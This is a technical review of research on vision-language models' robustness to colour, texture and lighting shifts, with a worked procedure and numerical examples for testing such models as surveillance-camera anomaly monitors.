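An Ishihara plate shows a number made of dots that differ from the surrounding dots only in colour. To read the number, a model has to use colour and join the dots into a shape. A model that ignored colour would fail, so success on these plates is not evidence of robustness to a colour shift.

*Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 25 colour-vision plates. When the prompt specified normal colour vision, GPT-4o read 90.5% of the numbers, mPLUG-Owl3 read 71.4%, and the other four models read between 0% and 52.4%. Only 21 of the plates show a number to people with normal vision, so each one accounts for almost five percentage points of a model's score.

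The main question was whether a model could answer as a colour-blind person would. All six could explain what colour blindness is, but when the prompt told them that they had red or green blindness, none answered more than 24% of the plates correctly. The test measures whether a model can predict what someone else sees, so a model could fail it and still be fully robust to recolouring. This ability matters when, for example, an assistant tells a colour-blind traveller to follow the green line.

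One of the controls bears on robustness to wording rather than colour. People with tritanopia, a rare blue-yellow deficiency, see the same numbers on these plates as everyone else, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 71.4% when the prompt mentioned the condition. The pictures were the same, so the wording or ordinary variation between answers must have caused the drop.

Ishihara's plates are over a century old and widely reproduced, so a model may also have memorised some of them. On ColorBench's computer-generated dot pictures, GPT-4o scored 58.6%, compared with 94% for people, and most open models scored below 30%. The two tests differ in other ways, since ColorBench also hides letters and is multiple-choice, but memorisation would lead to higher scores on Ishihara's plates than on ColorBench.

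For *ColorBlindnessEval*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 500 pictures showing numbers from 0 to 99 in dots of varying colour combinations. They compared nine models with people and found that the models often reported numbers that weren't there. Such pictures could become a robustness test if each number appeared in several colour pairs with the dots in the same places.

### Colours split into stripes and checks

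A screen makes yellow from tiny red and green lights that the eye blends together. Basoc, Cosma and Radoi (2026), in *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models*, exaggerate this effect by splitting a picture's colours into visible stripes or blocks. They made eight distortions:

| Distortion | What it adds to the picture |
|---|---|
| SCMix-1 | One stripe in the average colour of each patch, over greyscale |
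| SCMix-2 | Stripes of two kinds, red plus green and blue, over greyscale |
| SCMix-3A | Red, green and blue stripes over greyscale |
| SCMix-3B | Red, green and blue stripes, with lengths that match the amount of each colour in a patch |
| SCMix-6 | The same with six colours |
| Ostwald RGB | Vertical black, white and coloured lines |
| Ostwald Checker | A grid of black, white and coloured parts in a fixed order |
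| Ostwald Random | The same grid with black and white in random order |

The last three distortions use Ostwald's colour system, which describes a colour as a mixture of a pure hue, white and black. For example, the strawberry pixel (220, 40, 40) is roughly 70% pure red, 16% white and 14% black. For each distortion, the researchers varied a "degree" that sets the width of the stripes or blocks.

One study tested three sizes each of Gemma 3, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL on animals, paintings, landmarks and MME, a general benchmark of yes-or-no questions. On animals, the models scored almost perfectly on the original pictures but fell to around 50% after the first degrees of distortion. The drop was even steeper on the other datasets. The model family mattered more than the size of the language model, and the three sizes of Gemma 3 scored almost the same.

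Some errors were stranger than misidentifying an animal. When asked who had painted a distorted artwork, the 7B LLaVA named a dog as the artist. Qwen3-VL 30B sometimes responded to a distorted picture with the name of a famous Chinese painting.

Sixty-one students did the animal task at three levels of distortion, with three seconds for each picture. They were much more accurate than the average of the nine models, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the distortion grew. That average includes models that are several years old, so the gap between the students and the best model must be smaller.

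People often step back or squint to see through such a pattern. Basoc and colleagues imitated this by shrinking the picture and enlarging it again, or by blurring it. For Gemma 3 12B, shrinking by a factor of eight recovered the most accuracy, an increase of more than 30% at degree 10. Both treatments helped with SCMix-1 and Ostwald Checker but did almost nothing for SCMix-3A, whose bands of colour are too wide to average out.

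They also gave GPT-5 mini a tool for running code, which it could have used to blur the pictures itself. Accuracy did not improve, and they conclude that the model doesn't detect when its perception is unreliable. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy didn't improve even when the model had to use the tool. The model may have been unable to work out how the tool could help.

Spatial Colour Mixing is a severe test that combines a colour shift with a texture shift, because its stripes and grids add sharp edges and fine detail. The recovery after blurring suggests that the pattern causes much of the loss. Testing grey stripes of the same width and contrast would show how much of the loss is due to colour. Until someone runs that control, the results are weak evidence of how models would handle images from a camera with bad white balance.

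### Models from 2026

The models tested in ColorBench date from 2025 or earlier, but two later studies include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested both models, as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and five open models, on charts and patches of known colour.

Most of the models could tell which of two charts had the wrong white balance. GPT-5.4, Gemini and three of the open models were right on all 24 pairs. Claude named the colour of the tint correctly every time but chose the right chart only 16 times, which the researchers couldn't explain. Estimating the colour temperature of the light was harder. The average error was 715 to 1,056 kelvin for the three commercial models and 1,358 to 2,133 for the open ones. One version of Qwen3-VL answered 5,500 kelvin for every picture.

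In the task closest to robustness, models name the colour of the same patch under five lights, from 2,700 to 9,000 kelvin. The models gave the same name under 68% to 85% of the lights. However, a model can score highly by giving the same wrong name each time. The smallest Qwen3-VL reached 78% partly by calling nearly every warm-toned patch "brown".

Yue and colleagues therefore recalculated the score for patches that a model had named correctly in daylight. Seven of the eight models then tied at 73%, but only two or three of the eight patches qualified for each model, too few to rank the models. It is also debatable whether a patch should keep the same name when the light changes. If nothing else in the picture reveals the light, a white patch under an orange lamp looks just like an orange patch.

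Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, measured the second ability, keeping the same answer when an irrelevant colour changes. They used medical images, which start as grids of measured intensities. Software turns these into colours with a colormap, which may be plain grey or run, for example, from dark purple to yellow. The choice of colormap shouldn't affect a model's answer about whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and the prompts included an instruction to ignore it.

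Multimodal models can give different answers to the same question about the same picture, so a changed answer proves little by itself. The researchers handle this by comparing two kinds of variation:

dependence = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ).

Here pₖ is the distribution of answers under colormap k, p̄ is the average over all K colormaps, and H is entropy. Suppose a model always answers "yes" under three colormaps and "no" under the other three. Then p̄ has entropy 0.69 and each pₖ has entropy 0, so the dependence is 0.69. If the model answers "yes" half the time under every colormap, both entropies are 0.69 and the dependence is 0, because its answers vary just as much but not with the colormap.

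Vohra and colleagues asked four models about each of 64 chest X-rays, three times under each of six colormaps. The colormap had a statistically significant effect on every model's answers. The table shows the number of X-rays for which at least one colormap changed the model's majority answer in grey, along with the model's accuracy in grey and in colour.

| Model | Answers overturned (of 64) | Accuracy in grey | Accuracy, five coloured maps |
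|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.49–0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 0.69 | 0.64–0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.58 | 0.54–0.59 |

Repeating the question in grey would have changed only about four of Claude's answers and five of GPT-5.4's. Gemini's 14 changed answers were within the range expected from repetition. Claude's accuracy barely moved because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes.

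The fourth model, Qwen3-VL 235B, declined to answer 8% of the questions in grey and 27% to 38% in colour, and its accuracy fell from 0.54 in grey to between 0.32 and 0.41 in colour.

These X-rays were hard for the models. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and a model close to guessing may change its answers easily. On an easier set of medical questions, Claude was right 80% of the time with grey images and GPT-5.4 86%. Their answers still disagreed more often when the colormap changed than when the same input was repeated, but the effect was smaller than on the X-rays. A colormap also changes local contrast. The study did not test other harmless changes, such as moving the picture by one pixel, so some of the effect may be a general sensitivity to any change in the input.

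Adding a second reminder to ignore the colours did not reliably help. Vohra and colleagues tried it on eight combinations of model and image set. Disagreement fell detectably in one, rose in another, and did not clearly change in the other six.

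## Testing a multimodal monitor on the images it will receive

A benchmark of recoloured pictures contains many different questions, and nearly every picture has something to ask about. A monitor gets the same question repeatedly about images from the same few cameras, and the right answer is nearly always that nothing is happening. Its value depends on how well it handles the rare images that show an event. A model can do well on recoloured pictures and still be a poor monitor, so an operator has to test it separately as a monitor.

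### Missed events in surveillance video

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut the test videos of two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one, two or three seconds. They gave each clip to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model from 2025, and told it to reply 1 if the clip contained an anomaly and 0 if it didn't. A clip counted as anomalous if at least one of its frames was. The model had no training on either dataset.

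A person wrote one of the 13 prompts, and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini wrote the other 12 in three lengths. Each prompt also had a second version that listed the dataset's kinds of anomaly, such as fighting or theft. The table gives recall / precision, in percent, for four of the prompts on three-second clips. Recall is the share of anomalous clips that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged clips that were anomalous.

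| Prompt | ShanghaiTech, no list | ShanghaiTech, list | CHAD, no list | CHAD, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 5 / 94 | 36 / 89 | 8 / 98 | 7 / 90 |
| Medium, by ChatGPT 5.2 Instant | 4 / 100 | 53 / 81 | 7 / 95 | 11 / 89 |
| Long, by Gemini 3 Pro | 1 / 100 | 43 / 88 | 2 / 94 | 31 / 92 |
| Short, by Gemini 3 Pro | 18 / 82 | 48 / 81 | 12 / 94 | 31 / 91 |

Missed events were by far the main problem. Without the list, the model missed at least 82% of the anomalous clips, whatever the prompt, clip length or dataset. With the list, the best combination still missed 47% on ShanghaiTech and 66% on CHAD.

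Yao and colleagues conclude that the model mostly lacked explicit guidance, not the ability to see what was happening. This is partly convincing. The general prompts described an anomaly as something unusual or unsafe, without specifying, for example, that running was forbidden in a particular place, so some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as an anomaly. But such disagreements can't easily explain the many anomalies the model missed after it had the list. The study has no test, such as asking the model to describe the clip, that would separate failing to see an event from failing to report it.

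A prompt that works well for one set of cameras may work badly for another. The medium prompt by ChatGPT found 53% of the anomalies on ShanghaiTech but only 11% on CHAD. The 53% was the best result from 78 combinations of prompt, list and clip length, all compared on the same test clips, so it would probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

The precision figures look reassuring, but they depend on how common anomalies are:

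precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate (the share of normal clips that the model flags) and π is the share of clips with an anomaly. Suppose half of the test clips were anomalous. A recall of 53% and a precision of 81% would then mean that the model flagged about 12% of the normal clips. If only one clip in 100 contained an anomaly, as might happen on a fairly busy camera, the same model would raise about 23 false alarms for each anomaly it caught, and its precision would be 4%.

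The study changed the prompts and the clip length but not the images, so it provides no evidence about colour or texture shifts. CHAD has a higher resolution than ShanghaiTech, but it also has different scenes and events, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. Despite its general title, the study used only one model for detection. The results suggest that a monitor may miss most events even before any shift occurs.

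### People at a distance and in the dark

In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models a simpler question, whether a person was visible. They used 3D software to render images of one person in a desert, in an open field or on a ship wharf, at 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated security camera. Each metre of the scene covers about 188 pixels at the shortest distance and about 44 at the longest. The lighting imitates morning, noon, evening or midnight.

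The researchers also made enhanced copies of the midnight images using a program that brightens them, adjusts the colours, removes noise and increases local contrast. They call this night vision, although it uses no infrared light.

The evaluation covered 16 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini, and YOLO11x, a conventional object detector. The table gives percentages averaged over the three distances. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "person visible" and "no person visible".

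| Model | Day, accuracy | Midnight, accuracy / macro-F1 | Enhanced midnight, accuracy / macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 / 49.0 | 56.9 / 51.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.5 | 64.3 / 58.1 | 76.4 / 68.4 |
| InternVL3 8B | 92.8 | 68.4 / 61.5 | 79.0 / 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 97.8 | 78.7 / 70.7 | 74.7 / 67.2 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 99.5 | 77.0 / 69.1 | 85.8 / 77.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 86.3 / 52.4 | 86.9 / 53.1 |

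Gemma 3 4B had the highest accuracy at midnight, but its macro-F1 was only 52%. Most of the images showed a visible person, so a model that output "yes" for nearly every image would produce this pattern. Choosing a monitor by accuracy alone could therefore favour one that rarely outputs "no".

Another problem is that the correct label for a dark image depends on whether a human observer could make out the figure. People labelled 2,000 images, and a program trained on their answers labelled the rest, with about 90% accuracy in validation. A model that detects a figure too dark for people to see is marked wrong, even though the alarm would be useful to a security guard. To measure false alarms, a tester therefore needs images with nobody in them, because a "yes" marked wrong in SynDORBench may be a correct detection.

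Macro-F1 can rise as the task gets harder. At midnight, Gemma 3n E4B scored 59% at 5.4 metres and 81% at 23 metres. This is probably because more of the distant figures were invisible, which made "no person visible" a larger class and so easier to score well on. Separate rates for missed people and false alarms would not depend on the mix of images in this way.

The daylight results isolate the effect of distance fairly well. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 99% at 5.4 metres to 74% at 23 metres, and YOLO11x's fell from 95% to 53%. But Yee and colleagues did not isolate the effects of colour or texture. Distance removes contours as well as fine detail, and the midnight images lose brightness, contrast and colour together.

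### Adding a thermal image to a poor colour one

In *DUALVISION*, Majeedi, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave a multimodal model a thermal image alongside the colour one. Thermal cameras record the long-wave infrared that warm objects emit, so they need no lamp, unlike an ordinary security camera in infrared mode.

They added a small fusion module to LLaVA 1.5. Its vision encoder turns each image into a grid of 24 × 24 patch vectors. The module then updates each colour vector with information from the thermal vectors around the same place:

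z′ = z + W Σ αᵥtᵥ,

where z is the colour vector, tᵥ is a transformed thermal vector from a nearby patch, αᵥ is its learned weight and W is a matrix learned in training. The module does this three times, with a radius of one patch, then two, then three. The language model receives 576 vectors, as it would for a single image, instead of 1,152.

The test has 500 pairs of colour and thermal images, each with a yes-or-no question meant to require both images. The researchers applied blur, darkness or fog to the colour image at four strengths and left the thermal image unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent at the greatest strength of each effect.

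| Model and input | Clean | Blur | Darkness | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, colour only | 82.5 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Original LLaVA, both images | 81.2 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Retrained LLaVA, both images | 87.2 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| Fusion module, trained without degraded images | 88.2 | 76.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
| Fusion module, trained with degraded images | 88.4 | 82.6 | 86.6 | 80.8 |

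Adding the thermal image did not much help a model that hadn't learned to use it. In the strongest darkness, the original LLaVA did no better with both images than with the colour image alone. Claude Opus 4, a commercial model from 2025, also received both images, and its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 57.0%, not far above guessing.

Training on degraded colour images added 4.8 to 6.5 points at the strongest levels of damage, although the test used the same three kinds of damage as the training. The fusion design scored one to three points higher than LLaVA retrained on both images in the ordinary way.

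The gap between 63.0% and 82.6% under blur includes the effects of new training data, training on blurred images and the thermal camera. Majeedi and colleagues did not retrain a model on colour images alone, so it is unclear how much the camera contributed.

A retrained model that received only the thermal image scored 77.8%, which is surprisingly high for questions such as whether some wheelie bins are green. A model can apparently guess the answers to many of these questions without seeing colour, so the test may understate how much worse a monitor performs when colour is missing.

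This study did not isolate colour either. The darkness setting multiplies brightness by as little as 0.1 but adds no sensor noise, so it is milder than a real night. Fog washes out colour but also lowers contrast. Blur is closest to a texture shift, but it also weakens outlines. Majeedi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an ideal thermal camera, unaffected by these conditions.

### Measuring shifts in the alarm score

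A monitor's yes-or-no answers can stay the same while it gets close to failing. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, propose a way to measure such changes in detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors give an image x a score C(x) between 0 for real and 1 for generated. If T is a change such as compression, the score shift is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

The tester averages the shift in the detector's score separately over real images and generated ones. If both averages are near zero, the change has little effect. If scores rise for real images and fall for generated ones by about the same amount, the detector has become less certain. If scores for both kinds move in the same direction, the change itself biases the detector toward one class.

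To show how compression in the training data can bias a detector, Ricker and colleagues trained three detectors, each on 800 real and 800 generated images. The first was trained with compression applied at random to both kinds, and its average shifts over the range of compression levels were 0.08 for real images and −0.03 for generated ones. The second was trained on compressed real images and uncompressed generated ones. It learned to treat compression as a sign that an image was real, and its average shifts were −0.49 for real images and −0.57 for generated ones, both towards "real". The third was trained with the imbalance reversed, and compression shifted its results for both kinds towards "generated".

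The same could happen to a monitor. If a team trains one on daytime recordings of break-ins and long stretches of quiet night video, it will learn to associate grey pictures with nothing happening, and it will be least likely to raise an alarm at night.

Accuracy can hide such a bias. Compression lowered the average score of AIDE, one of six published detectors in the study, by 0.55 on real images and 0.53 on generated ones. Its accuracy still rose, because it had initially mistaken many real images for generated ones and the lower scores corrected some of those errors. Its AUC, the chance that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one, also rose. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it wouldn't change if every score fell by the same amount.

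Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor has an alarm threshold of 0.5. By day, a typical event scores 0.90 and a typical empty scene 0.55, so the empty scene causes a false alarm. In greyscale, the scores are 0.60 and 0.25. Accuracy has improved, because the monitor still detects the event and no longer raises the false alarm. But both scores fell by 0.30, and a further drop of 0.15 on a foggy evening would lower the event's score to 0.45, so the monitor would miss it.

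BIAS-ID can mistake lost detail for bias. Suppose images are so dark that nothing is visible, and the monitor gives every scene 0.05, the score it gives empty scenes by day. The shift from the daytime score is zero for empty scenes and strongly negative for events, so the averages don't cancel, and BIAS-ID would classify the monitor as biased. More balanced training images can correct a bias but can't restore lost detail. A simple way to tell which problem it is would be to have a person look at the same images.

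Ricker and colleagues also converted images to greyscale, which changes only their colour. Performance fell for five of the six detectors, and two tended to label greyscale generated images as real. These detectors look for faint traces of how an image was made, so their results are a poor guide to how a monitor for people and vehicles would respond, though the same measurement is more applicable to such a monitor.

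A multimodal model that replies only 1 or 0 still assigns each reply a probability, and the probability of 1 can serve as the score. If the provider doesn't supply that probability, the tester can ask the question 20 times and use the share of 1s. Estimates from small image samples are unreliable. With 50 real images, the 95% confidence interval for AIDE's average shift was about 0.20 wide, compared with 0.07 for 500.

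### A test procedure

An operator can combine these lessons in a test on the camera's own images.

1. **List the expected shifts.** Look through recordings from full days and different seasons. Note when the camera switches to infrared, which lamps come on, how the white balance drifts and when compression gets heavier.
2. **Collect paired images.** Ask volunteers to act out the events and keep still for a moment while someone switches the camera between colour and infrared. Record the same places empty, too. For simpler shifts, make altered copies of existing images.
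3. **Fix everything else.** Keep the model version, prompt, clip length, image size and alarm threshold the same throughout. Choose the prompt and the threshold beforehand, on other images.
4. **Repeat some inputs unchanged.** As in the X-ray study by Vohra and colleagues, a shift has to change more answers than repetition does.
5. **Change one property at a time.** Test the combinations only after the single changes.
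6. **Count missed events and false alarms for each condition.** Record the average score shift for events and for empty scenes beside them.

The third step matters because changing the prompt can affect results more than changing the images. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, adding a list of anomalies to one prompt raised F1 from 0.09 to 0.64. If a tester improved the prompt between the daytime and night-time tests, the better prompt could hide a serious drop in performance at night.

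To test the switch to infrared one change at a time, a team might make a greyscale copy, a darker copy and a slightly blurred copy of each daytime image. If the greyscale copies account for most of the drop in performance, the model depends on colour. If the model handles all three changes well, even combined, but fails on the staged infrared images, the cause must be something the copies lack, such as the pale jackets and bright hedges seen in infrared.

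The tester should count events rather than frames. If a break-in lasts a minute and the monitor raises an alarm on the fifth frame, it has caught the break-in, and the frames it missed don't matter much. Testing on sixty separate break-ins also gives a much better estimate of recall than testing on sixty frames of one break-in.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester has 10,000 frames, of which 100 each show a different event and 9,900 show none. The tester runs the monitor on colour images and then on infrared images of the same scenes.

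| | Colour | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Missed events | 10 | 40 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 3% |
| False alarms | 99 | 297 |
| All alarms | 189 | 357 |
| Precision | 48% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 96.6% |

Missed events quadruple and false alarms triple, but accuracy falls by only 2.3 percentage points. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.0% accurate, which is better than the tested monitor in either case.

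Moving the alarm threshold can't fix a rise in both misses and false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more events but add false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. If misses had risen while false alarms fell, all the scores might have dropped, and a separate threshold for infrared could have been enough.

Testers also need to convert the false-alarm rate into a daily number. A camera that sends the monitor one frame per second produces 86,400 frames a day. A 1% rate would produce about 860 false alarms a day, which is already too many for most guards, and a 3% rate would produce about 2,600.

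With only 100 events, the 60% recall has a standard error of about five points, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. That is precise enough to show that infrared is a problem, but not to choose between two remedies that differ by a few points.

### Choosing a remedy

**Retraining** is the best-supported option when the team knows which shift to expect. In DUALVISION, training on degraded images did not worsen performance on clean ones, but that result comes from one old model. The training set also needs real infrared images, with events and empty scenes in similar proportions to the colour images, so that the model doesn't learn to associate grey with either. If the retrained model does worse by day, the team can reuse the break-even calculation for greyscale images, replacing accuracy with missed events and false alarms.

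Preprocessing the images avoids retraining the model. Enhancing the midnight images raised macro-F1 for 16 of the 18 systems that Yee and colleagues tested, by about ten points for GPT-4o mini. It lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL 7B by 3.5 points, so a filter that helps one model may harm another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming*, warn that restoring an image before the model receives it often adds false textures or changes the image's meaning. A tester should therefore check whether enhancement causes new false alarms, as well as whether it recovers missed events. Correcting the model's scores at inference, as Qiu and colleagues did, also avoids retraining.

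An added sensor can supply information that the colour camera never recorded, which retraining and filtering cannot do. Besides thermal cameras, researchers have tried event cameras, which respond to changes in brightness. Zhang and colleagues combined an event camera with Qwen models and tested them at 17 brightness levels, from a twentieth of normal to 20 times normal. For the 7B model, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 53.1% on multiple-choice questions and from 72.7% to 74.7% on counting objects. These are averages over all the levels, so we can't tell from them at which levels accuracy improved, and the tests varied only brightness. An event camera also records very little of a person who is standing still. Both thermal and event cameras have to be aligned with the colour camera, and the model has to be trained to use them. If the only problem is a dark corner, adding a lamp may be better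 than adding a sensor.

**Passing cases to a person** works well for false alarms. In the invented example, a guard who checked all 357 infrared alarms could dismiss the 297 false ones, but would not see the 40 missed events because they raised no alarm. To find those, the monitor needs a second, lower threshold that sends doubtful frames for review without raising an alarm. Suppose this adds 500 frames, which contain 25 of the 40 missed events. The guard then checks 857 frames instead of 357, and 15 events are still missed.

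This only works if missed events tend to score higher than empty scenes. If the guard instead looked at 500 random frames from the 9,643 that raised no alarm, those frames would contain about two of the missed events. Random checks catch few of these events, but over several months they let the operator estimate how many the monitor is missing.
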